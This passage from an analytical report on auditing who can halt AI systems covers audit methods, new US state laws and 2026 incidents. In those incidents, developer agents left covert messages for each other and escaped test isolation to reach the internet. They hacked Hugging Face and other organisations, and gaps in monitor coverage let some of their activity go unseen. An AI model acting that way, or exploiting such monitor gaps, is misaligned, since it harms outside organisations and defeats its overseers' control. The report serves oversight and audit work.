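A personal signature gives one powerful person a reason to ask what evidence supports it, which approval by "senior management" may not. It is weaker as evidence, because the chief executive certifies that the firm complies and that a review took place, not that the controls worked every day of the year. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, reports that some firms failed to document the review, for instance by keeping no inventory of the systems and thresholds they had reviewed.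 FINRA also asks firms whether they test their controls and how they use the test for the certification, which suggests that some chief executives sign without testing. Brokers had to comply with the rule from July 2011, and Knight's router failed just over a year later.

The payment firm could borrow from both. Risk management would write the yearly report, internal auditors would repeat some of the tests, and the chief executive would sign a statement that names the evidence, such as "I have read the results of 58 calls and four drills, including three misses". That is harder to sign without reading the results than "our controls are effective".

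### Checklists or tests

Nobody has settled how to audit human oversight of AI under the EU's AI Act. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect practice to fall somewhere between checklists and experiments. A checklist would turn Article 14 into items an auditor can tick, such as whether there is a stop button and whether someone has told the overseers that people tend to trust AI too much. This is cheap and familiar, but an organisation could satisfy every item even if its overseers could not prevent any harm.

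The alternative to a checklist is to test overseers while they monitor a system for a set time, measuring whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when they should and override the right decisions. These tests require people trained in experimental methods, and often several studies. Results from a hospital may not apply to a bank. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests, and whether to do so after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, with auditors running tests when the checklist doesn't give a clear enough result.

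An unclear checklist result seems the wrong trigger for testing halt authority. Peach Bottom would have clearly passed a checklist, since its operators had licences, training and a complete rota. Auditors should test the halt even when every item on the checklist is met.

The authority to halt a system also takes less work to test than most of what Langer and colleagues have in mind. They point out that some requirements have no agreed right answer, such as fairness, whose several definitions cannot all hold at once. A drill avoids this problem because whoever plants the fault knows that it calls for a stop. The drill takes some preparation and a night's work, and doesn't need a psychologist, although one might help explain why an engineer hesitated.

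Published standards would help, but the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC and their international counterparts, ISO and IEC, were still drafting theirs when Langer and colleagues wrote. Langer and colleagues argue that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company can always justify its choices afterwards as the best available. A firm can limit this by writing down its own thresholds before the audit period starts.

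In May 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) published a fuller list, its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, for EU institutions to assess themselves. The list includes a formal mechanism that lets operators use "stop-the-line" authority over a whole system without reprisal. Organisations should also record and analyse every override, commission independent audits, and regularly plant anomalies to measure how accurately and quickly operators respond. The EDPS recommends these measures because, in its view, the effectiveness of oversight depends on how organisations design it and carry it out. It also warns against treating oversight as a remedy for a bad system, and thinks a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not be in use yet.

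The EDPS states that the list is not a formal compliance tool, and an auditor of halt authority would have to add to it. No item covers whether somebody is on duty whenever the system is running, or whether anyone has recently tried to stop it. The suggested sampling rate for decision logs, 10 per cent, is also unsuitable for some systems. The company whose agents took 1.2 million actions in six months would have to read 120,000 entries to find perhaps two or three that called for a halt.

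In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a template that auditors can use to describe who oversees a system and how. They were concerned that poorly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. The template separates three kinds of oversight. In real-time oversight, people halt or override single outputs; in systemic oversight, they redesign or retrain the system; and in compliance oversight, they enforce legal and contractual duties. For each, the organisation records what the overseers monitor, how they decide, and what they can do. It must also consider whether they have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and whether the intervention is feasible given its cost and the time available.

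The researchers tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people shared the job of overseer and each might leave a problem to the other. The riders at Davis station were in a similar position. Finding such a gap on paper is useful, but the researchers ran these exercises themselves, and the results don't show that organisations with a completed template stop more failures.

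Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. That is the right aim, but an auditor can't measure that reduction in one year for a system that seldom fails, so the audit has to rely on drills and planted faults instead.

### Whether a firm can stage its audit

Audits can reward organisations for keeping tidy files. Brokers could satisfy FINRA's complaint about missing inventories by writing better inventories, whether or not their controls improved. An organisation that knows the auditor will ask for minutes of the quarterly oversight meeting will produce them, which leaves its staff less time to watch the system.

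Unannounced tests are harder to fake than drill records, because someone can spend half an hour writing up a drill that never took place. To pass 29 calls on random nights, a firm needs a person who answers, can log in and has an active hold button. The firm doesn't know which nights the auditor will choose, so it has to fill the post every night.

Audit tests work only if staff can't predict them. Airport screeners recognised the bag that testers used, and a firm that knows its auditor always visits in October will make sure it is well staffed that month. The auditor also needs permission to ring engineers at night, so at least one manager will know that the testing programme exists, but that manager shouldn't know the dates.

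Unannounced tests are less useful for finding out whether managers would punish a stop. An engineer may hold the queue promptly in every drill because drills have no consequences, and still hesitate when a hold would delay the firm's largest customer. The best evidence is what happened to people who stopped the system in the past. The auditor has to learn this from interviews, which a firm can prepare its staff for.

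### Inside or outside auditors

Internal auditors usually have better access. They know which engineer wrote the script that restarts the agents, and they can enter the office at night with their own badge. Outside auditors have to negotiate for what they see, and Illinois' new audit law lets AI developers restrict their note-taking and copying and require them to read documents on the premises.

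Internal auditors are less independent than external ones, because they work for the people they may have to criticise. The quality assurance staff at Peach Bottom and TSA's local testers both had this problem, which suggests the reporting line matters more than the job title. Internal auditors should therefore report to the board or its audit committee, not to the head of IT.

Outside auditors aren't fully independent either, since the company usually pays them. Rules against fees that depend on the result address the most direct form of this pressure, but an auditor who wants the contract again next year still has a reason to be lenient. A company could reduce this pressure by appointing each auditor for a single three-year term, so that no report affects a renewal.

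Skill may be the scarcest of the three. Few people understand the software, auditing and how people behave on a night shift. When California's legislators considered a register of AI auditors, a witness for the state's Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature. According to Citizen Portal, she argued that the field lacks objective standards for judging auditors, and that a register without them would encourage poor audits. A supporter replied, in effect, that audited accounts create public confidence in business and that registered auditors could do the same for AI. But financial auditors work to detailed standards, so the Chamber's concern seems justified for judgments about a model's safety. It is less serious for halt authority, where much of the work is phoning people and timing their responses.

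It makes sense for most organisations to have internal auditors run the tests all year and an outside auditor repeat a few at times the outsider chooses. If the internal auditors' calls succeed 98 per cent of the time and the outsider's 70 per cent, someone has probably been warning the engineers before the internal tests. Evaluators who work inside an AI developer but answer to an outside body would have some of the advantages of both internal and outside auditors.

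### What the new state laws require

In 2026 California and Illinois passed the first American laws on auditing AI developers. The regulatory news service MLex (2026) links the demand for them to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had bypassed safeguards during cybersecurity tests and reached external computer systems. Policymakers are less willing to let developers assess themselves if the developers' own agents can act in ways they did not expect.

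California's two laws regulate the auditors. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI. The agency must consider whether they employ competent staff, manage conflicts of interest and remain independent of the companies they assess. The auditors may charge market rates, but not fees that depend on the result.

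SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to undergo an audit, and the office of its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary. Developers may still have a reason to volunteer, because an audit to a recognised standard is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

The second law sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may sell or conduct certain audits without registering. Auditors must give the company a report with a signed statement that they followed the law, and may not retaliate against whistleblowers. They may not seek a job with the company while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards. That would have been a better safeguard, because an auditor can easily wait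 to apply until the report is finished.

Neither California law mentions halt authority. Audits under SB 813 could cover it indirectly, because they examine the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. If legislators adopt the shutdown protocols that the governor's experts recommended, the auditors would check them.

Illinois' SB 315, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, goes further. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first US law to mandate third-party audits of large AI developers. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028 they must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance.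 Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

The law firm Cooley (2026) sees in the Act a shift from documenting how companies manage risk to demonstrating that their processes operate as intended. Auditors call this operating effectiveness, and the duty to comply with the framework does make it relevant. But the Act leaves the method to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for AI. It gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, but doesn't mention a right to interview staff alone or to test anything without notice. An auditor could therefore meet the Act's wording with a report based only on documents.

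Halt authority isn't on the list of subjects a framework must cover. The closest subjects are responding to critical safety incidents and managing the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementation. The Act doesn't define internal controls, and a senior person with power to implement a framework may not be the engineer on duty when a model has to be stopped.

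The Illinois audit's coverage of halt authority therefore depends largely on what the developer's framework promises. If the framework states that a named duty officer may shut a model down without asking permission, and that somebody is on duty at all hours, the auditor has to check whether the company kept to this. The auditor has little to check if the framework promises only to "respond appropriately" to incidents. The law may thus encourage developers to promise less, although customers and regulators can compare the published frameworks and ask why one doesn't name anyone who can shut a model down. The law also requires each audit report to describe its methodology and the information the auditor reviewed. Unless the company redacts that part, readers will be able to see whether the auditor tested night cover by phoning the people on duty.

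## Judging AI developers' claims that they can and will stop

Illinois won't require audits of AI developers until 2028. Until then, anyone who wants to know whether a developer would stop a dangerous system has to rely mainly on the company's policies, its incident reports and its past behaviour. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work after their models broke into other organisations' computers, and Anthropic withdrew two models from all its users after a government order.

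### What the policies assign

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts models by the severe harm they could do. A model at the "High" level must have adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level must also have them during development. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff judges whether the safeguards are adequate. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group makes recommendations and the company's leadership makes the final decision, so the group cannot halt development or release on its own.

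That is a reasonable way to decide whether to release a model next month, but it doesn't help much when a test goes wrong at night. OpenAI (2026) announced a separate governance framework covering incident response in May. Three months later, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* still listed "decision rights" among the things the company had to clarify, including who may pause or end dangerous activity and who approves a restart. OpenAI is also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

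Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) calls a voluntary framework. The company rewrote it in February 2026. The news site Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the new version drops a pledge to pause development when safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In April the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, according to the change log in Anthropic (2026).

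A good authority register includes both a duty to stop and the freedom to do so. Anthropic's policy has kept the freedom but weakened the duty, which makes it harder to audit, because a company that is only free to pause complies whether or not it pauses. In Anthropic's defence, a pledge that it would have broken under competitive pressure was worth little, and it did pause some work in July without the old pledge. But customers can no longer tell from the policy in advance when the company would have to stop.

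The log doesn't identify a position with the authority to order a pause. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, but an outsider can't tell from the title alone whether its holder may stop a training run on their own initiative. Since late April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to oversee its public mission, may request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. These powers help the trust learn of a danger, but they don't let it stop a model. Anthropic has also expanded the ways staff can report breaches of the policy, which may help those who are afraid to speak up.

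Less evidence is available about Google. It took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside four companies, described in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Taking part counts in Google's favour, but it does not show outsiders who at Google DeepMind could stop a training run, or who stands in for them at night.

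Long vacancies in senior safety posts would weaken any of these arrangements. Outsiders can detect them only if a company publishes who holds each post and from when. Anthropic did so in October 2024, when it announced that co-founder Jared Kaplan would succeed fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish as Responsible Scaling Officer. The announcement suggests a direct handover, but it can't show that the post has stayed filled since. OpenAI describes its Safety Advisory Group by function, so the group could lose its most experienced member without any change to that description. An auditor should ask both companies for every holder's start and end dates, and for the name of anyone who filled in between holders.

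### The alert of 27 June

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do at their most capable, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other.

Agents left each other messages from 12 May and reached the internet by 26 May. An internal team noticed an agent doing both around that time. But the leaders who handled a related incident on 5 July did not know about the improvised message board or what it meant, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

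On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a security tool raised an alert. The on-call responders traced the activity to agents in the hacking test, found that the agents were using the message board, and advised that nobody needed to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats this as one of several missed warnings. It is the most informative one for judging halt authority, because the alert reached people on duty who found out what was going on and then let it continue.

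OpenAI doesn't explain the advice. The suspicious activity may have looked normal to the responders because it came from a hacking test. If so, they explained the alarm away, as Enbridge's staff did.

The restart is also similar. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded an internal software service, and the next day staff took it offline. They fixed the weaknesses they had found, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again. Stopping the tests on 27 June might therefore only have delayed the attack, if the same people had restarted them after a similar repair. To prevent the attack, somebody would have had to ask why the agents kept looking for a way out.

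OpenAI also had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests. So although people were on call for security alerts, nobody was following what the agents planned to do.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's own security team and AI agents detected and stopped it without knowing where it came from, as Perez notes. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, agents set off an alert at OpenAI by attacking the company's own network. This was a separate attack, and on 20 July staff connected it to the one on Hugging Face only after finding Hugging Face passwords among the agents'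 files. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's network, the company might have taken much longer to learn that it was responsible.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI, which hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports a six-day examination of the incident, carried out on OpenAI's premises for METR and the non-profit Redwood Research. It covers the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July, before OpenAI's response began. OpenAI's admission about 27 June is still fairly credible, because the company had little reason to invent a decision that makes it look bad.

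### The delay before anyone could decide

Nobody can decide to stop something they don't know about. The table shows how long that took in five cases.

| Event | Began | When the developer knew | Delay | Who stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet during training | 26 May | Around the same time, but only one team | Short, but 40 days passed before staff took the service offline | OpenAI, after an outage |
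| OpenAI's agents access a Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 44 to 74 days | Not established |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | April | By 23 July, when it halted external hacking tests | Probably 12 weeks or more for the earliest case | Not established |
| An OpenAI research model reaches the internet | About 20 September | Apparently the same day | A day or less | OpenAI |

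Anthropic disclosed the breaches by its Claude models on 30 July. According to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), they happened in wrongly configured evaluations dating back to April. The estimate of 12 weeks assumes that Anthropic discovered the breaches shortly before the halt. If it knew earlier, it took less time to notice them and more time to decide to halt.

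The last incident probably happened on 20 September, the date given in a Press Trust of India report from that month. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause ended on 1 October after 11 days, which also points to 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, which would mean that OpenAI waited more than two weeks before pausing, but that date is probably an error.

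If so, OpenAI reacted much faster in September than in July. But one quick response doesn't establish a trend, and incidents that are discovered promptly are the easiest to count. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI found these cases in a broad review of past activity that began after the Hugging Face attack. Many had presumably gone unnoticed when they happened, so the delays in the table may not be the longest.

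OpenAI's time to halt for the attack on Hugging Face was more than nine days, because stopping the test didn't stop every copy of the model. OpenAI began stopping the hacking tests soon after the alert of 19 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026) announced on 28 July that the company had deactivated the research model. On 29 July staff found and shut down one more version from the same family, which was getting little use. A drill that ended when the test stopped would have missed this version. Checking a complete list of running copies in advance would have saved up to nine days.

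### A half-hour to rule out danger

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule the company has since introduced for its on-call staff. Automated monitors watch the models' reasoning and actions and should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

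OpenAI's new rule is better designed than Enbridge's ten-minute rule because it requires staff to prove that the alarm is false, whereas Enbridge's let them carry on as soon as they had an explanation. On 27 June the responders had already established that the activity was real, so the new rule would have required them to pause the test if the monitors had classed the alert among the most serious, such as a breach of a critical security boundary. Staff may still have more discretion over lesser alerts.

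The two half-hours give agents an hour before a pause is due. On 11 July, the agents uploaded a file to Hugging Face and 29 minutes later were sharing working passwords to its systems with each other. A pause after an hour can prevent a break-in only if the monitors detect the preparations for it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it after using lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring.

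OpenAI is also working on a system that ends a test if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. Like the vigilance device in a train cab, it would reveal an unstaffed post the first time a page went unanswered. The August documents do not report how often or how quickly staff answer their pages, or whether anyone has tested their response at night.

Monitors also miss any activity they do not cover. Researchers from METR and Redwood estimated that only 75 to 94 per cent of the traffic from OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. If dangerous actions were spread evenly over that traffic, 6 to 25 per cent of them would have raised no alert. The estimate describes the system on or before 21 July. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for all training and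 tests in which its more capable models use tools, and says that this uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

### 12 June: a full stop that nobody had planned

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of security organisations could use, but with filters that diverted requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

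As a test, this most resembled an announced live stop. The government identified the problem, notified the company and made the decision, so Anthropic only had to carry out the stop and confirm it. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic can withdraw a public model from all its customers at short notice. A record of how long each step took would strengthen this evidence, because the 90 minutes was the government's deadline, not a measured time. The episode also doesn't show what happened to agents partway through long tasks.

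The June stop can't show whether Anthropic would have stopped by its own choice, because the company thought the stop was wrong. The government cited a method of getting round the filters. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models could do similar things, and that nobody had shown any harm. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model that month at the government's request and under protest. Both cases show that developers will comply with strong outside pressure. However, an executive order signed a week before the June directive does not specify who may order such a halt.

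Anthropic could exclude some customers only by cutting off all of them. The kill functionality required of European trading firms is meant to avoid this problem. In future decisions, a person who can only stop everything will hesitate longer than one who can stop a part.

The restart was more careful. Anthropic trained a new filter against the method the government had cited, and access returned in stages until Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. This meant the company could not decide alone that the danger had passed.

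### Real authority, or discretion after harm

OpenAI's pauses during the summer were narrower than some headlines suggested. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that ran the agents' test environments, which it also used for training. For two weeks it then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says that other research, training and products continued.

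OpenAI's September pause covered the training and internal use of its most capable models. During the pause, the company set teams of agents to break out of its test environments. The agents escaped in several ways, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming on 1 October. Also in September, it shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

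Anthropic halted its external hacking tests from 23 July. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had also paused some riskier training environments for several weeks.

The expense of these decisions is a good reason to take them seriously. OpenAI describes "great cost and delays" to its research, and a company that only wanted to look responsible could have chosen something cheaper. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example, because OpenAI acted on test results before the public had the model. The September pause also counts in the company's favour, since it followed a much smaller incident than July's, which OpenAI had already contained.

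A sceptic would reply that the most important pauses came after the harm. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development for safety reasons. Its first such pause therefore came in the summer when its agents attacked another company. The lack of earlier pauses could mean that OpenAI had no good reason to pause, but the warnings of May and June suggest that it had at least one and did not act on it.

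The sceptic could add that no rule seems to have forced the summer pause. According to Fortune, the Preparedness Framework committed OpenAI to pausing development of any model that reached the Critical level, and OpenAI determined on 7 August that its Astra model might have reached that level for hacking. But the wording of the company's 18 August announcement suggests that the two-week pause was already over, in which case it began by 4 August, before OpenAI made that determination. OpenAI separately described the pause as a response to the Hugging Face incident. Its leaders seem to have chosen to pause because of that incident, perhaps with early evidence about Astra in mind.

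The two sides are partly talking about different people. The pauses are fairly strong evidence that OpenAI's leaders can stop expensive training when they decide to. They are much weaker evidence about on-call engineers, who have to act before the leaders know that anything is wrong. In the best-documented decision by on-call staff before the attack, on 27 June, they let the test run. The new half-hour rule may well have changed this, but the rule is only evidence of how the process is designed, not of how it operates in practice.

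OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing how many serious alerts it has had since August, how many led to a pause within half an hour, and how many of those pauses turned out to be unnecessary. A few unnecessary pauses would be reassuring, provided nobody had suffered for ordering one. Anthropic set a useful precedent in 2024 by publishing a list of its failures to follow its own policy, including a set of tests it finished three days late.

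### The five conditions applied

The table compares this evidence with the five conditions for a working halt. "Open" means that the companies' incident reports and policy summaries don't establish whether a condition is met. Google isn't in the table because the evidence from METR's pilot leaves all five conditions open.

| Condition | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The stop mechanism works | Partly shown. Staff stopped the hacking tests in July but found another version of the model days later. In August, tools to stop all tests of one type were still in development. | Shown for withdrawing a public model from all users. Open for training runs and internal agents. |
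| A named holder is available at every hour | The most serious alerts page staff day and night. Names, deputies and response times are open. | Policy has provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer. Deputies and night cover are open. |
| The holder may stop the system unasked | Since August, staff who receive a page may end the experiment. In late August OpenAI was still clarifying who may stop or restart a run. | The company is free to pause. Which post may order it is open. |
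| The holder will know when to stop | Monitoring missed 6 to 25 per cent of powerful agents' traffic in July. OpenAI has expanded it since. | Doubtful for hacking tests before July, since breaches dated back to April. Open since then. |
| There is enough time | Up to an hour from detection to a required pause. Enough only if monitors catch the preparations. | The government allowed 90 minutes in June. The time taken is open. |

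Neither company describes a timed halt drill in its incident reports or policy summaries. Such a description would answer several of the open points. These gaps don't prove that the arrangements are missing, since a company may have an excellent rota and keep it private, partly because an attacker could exploit knowing who is on call. It could still publish the share of test calls that staff answered and the slowest response time, without naming anyone.

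### Evaluators inside the building

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this, and Sam Altman did the same for OpenAI. The head of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but, going by Perez's account, made no such commitment. Perez objects that these proposals address how fast companies develop new models, not who may stop a system that is already running.

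An evaluator on the premises could still help to answer the question. Someone in the room on 27 June could have recorded who decided to let the test run and why, and could have told somebody outside the response team that agents were communicating when they shouldn't have been able to.

OpenAI had already tried a small version of this from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, and both had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system* reports that the researchers found a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. The same exercise produced the estimate that 75 to 94 per cent of traffic was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers have not checked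 the repairs.

Such an arrangement is also far from an unrestricted inspection. In the pilot, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used OpenAI's devices. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The researchers had agreed not to disclose anything it removed on their own, though they expect later evaluations to be more open.

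Their earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack was done on better terms. They could state that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it. Even so, a reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that nobody should call it independent, because OpenAI could edit the report and refuse future access. The comment goes too far if it means that the findings are worthless, since the report was unflattering to OpenAI. But evaluators who need an invitation to return, like auditors who hope to be rehired, have a reason to be tactful.

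Reuters has reported that AI companies worry evaluators might take secrets to a rival. Testing halt authority should be easier to agree on than most evaluations because it requires very little secret information. An evaluator needs to see whether the person on call answers, has working access and can stop a harmless test run, but doesn't need to know how the company trains its models.

The White House accord of 29 September could extend such checks to more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump, and it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, so a company that appoints a lenient auditor, or none, breaks no law. Outsiders most need to know whether on-call staff would stop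 a run in time. An auditor who tested operating effectiveness could establish that, but the signatures alone are not evidence of it. The first useful evidence would be an auditor's report that gives how many unannounced calls the auditor made, at what hours, and how many led staff to stop a test run in time.
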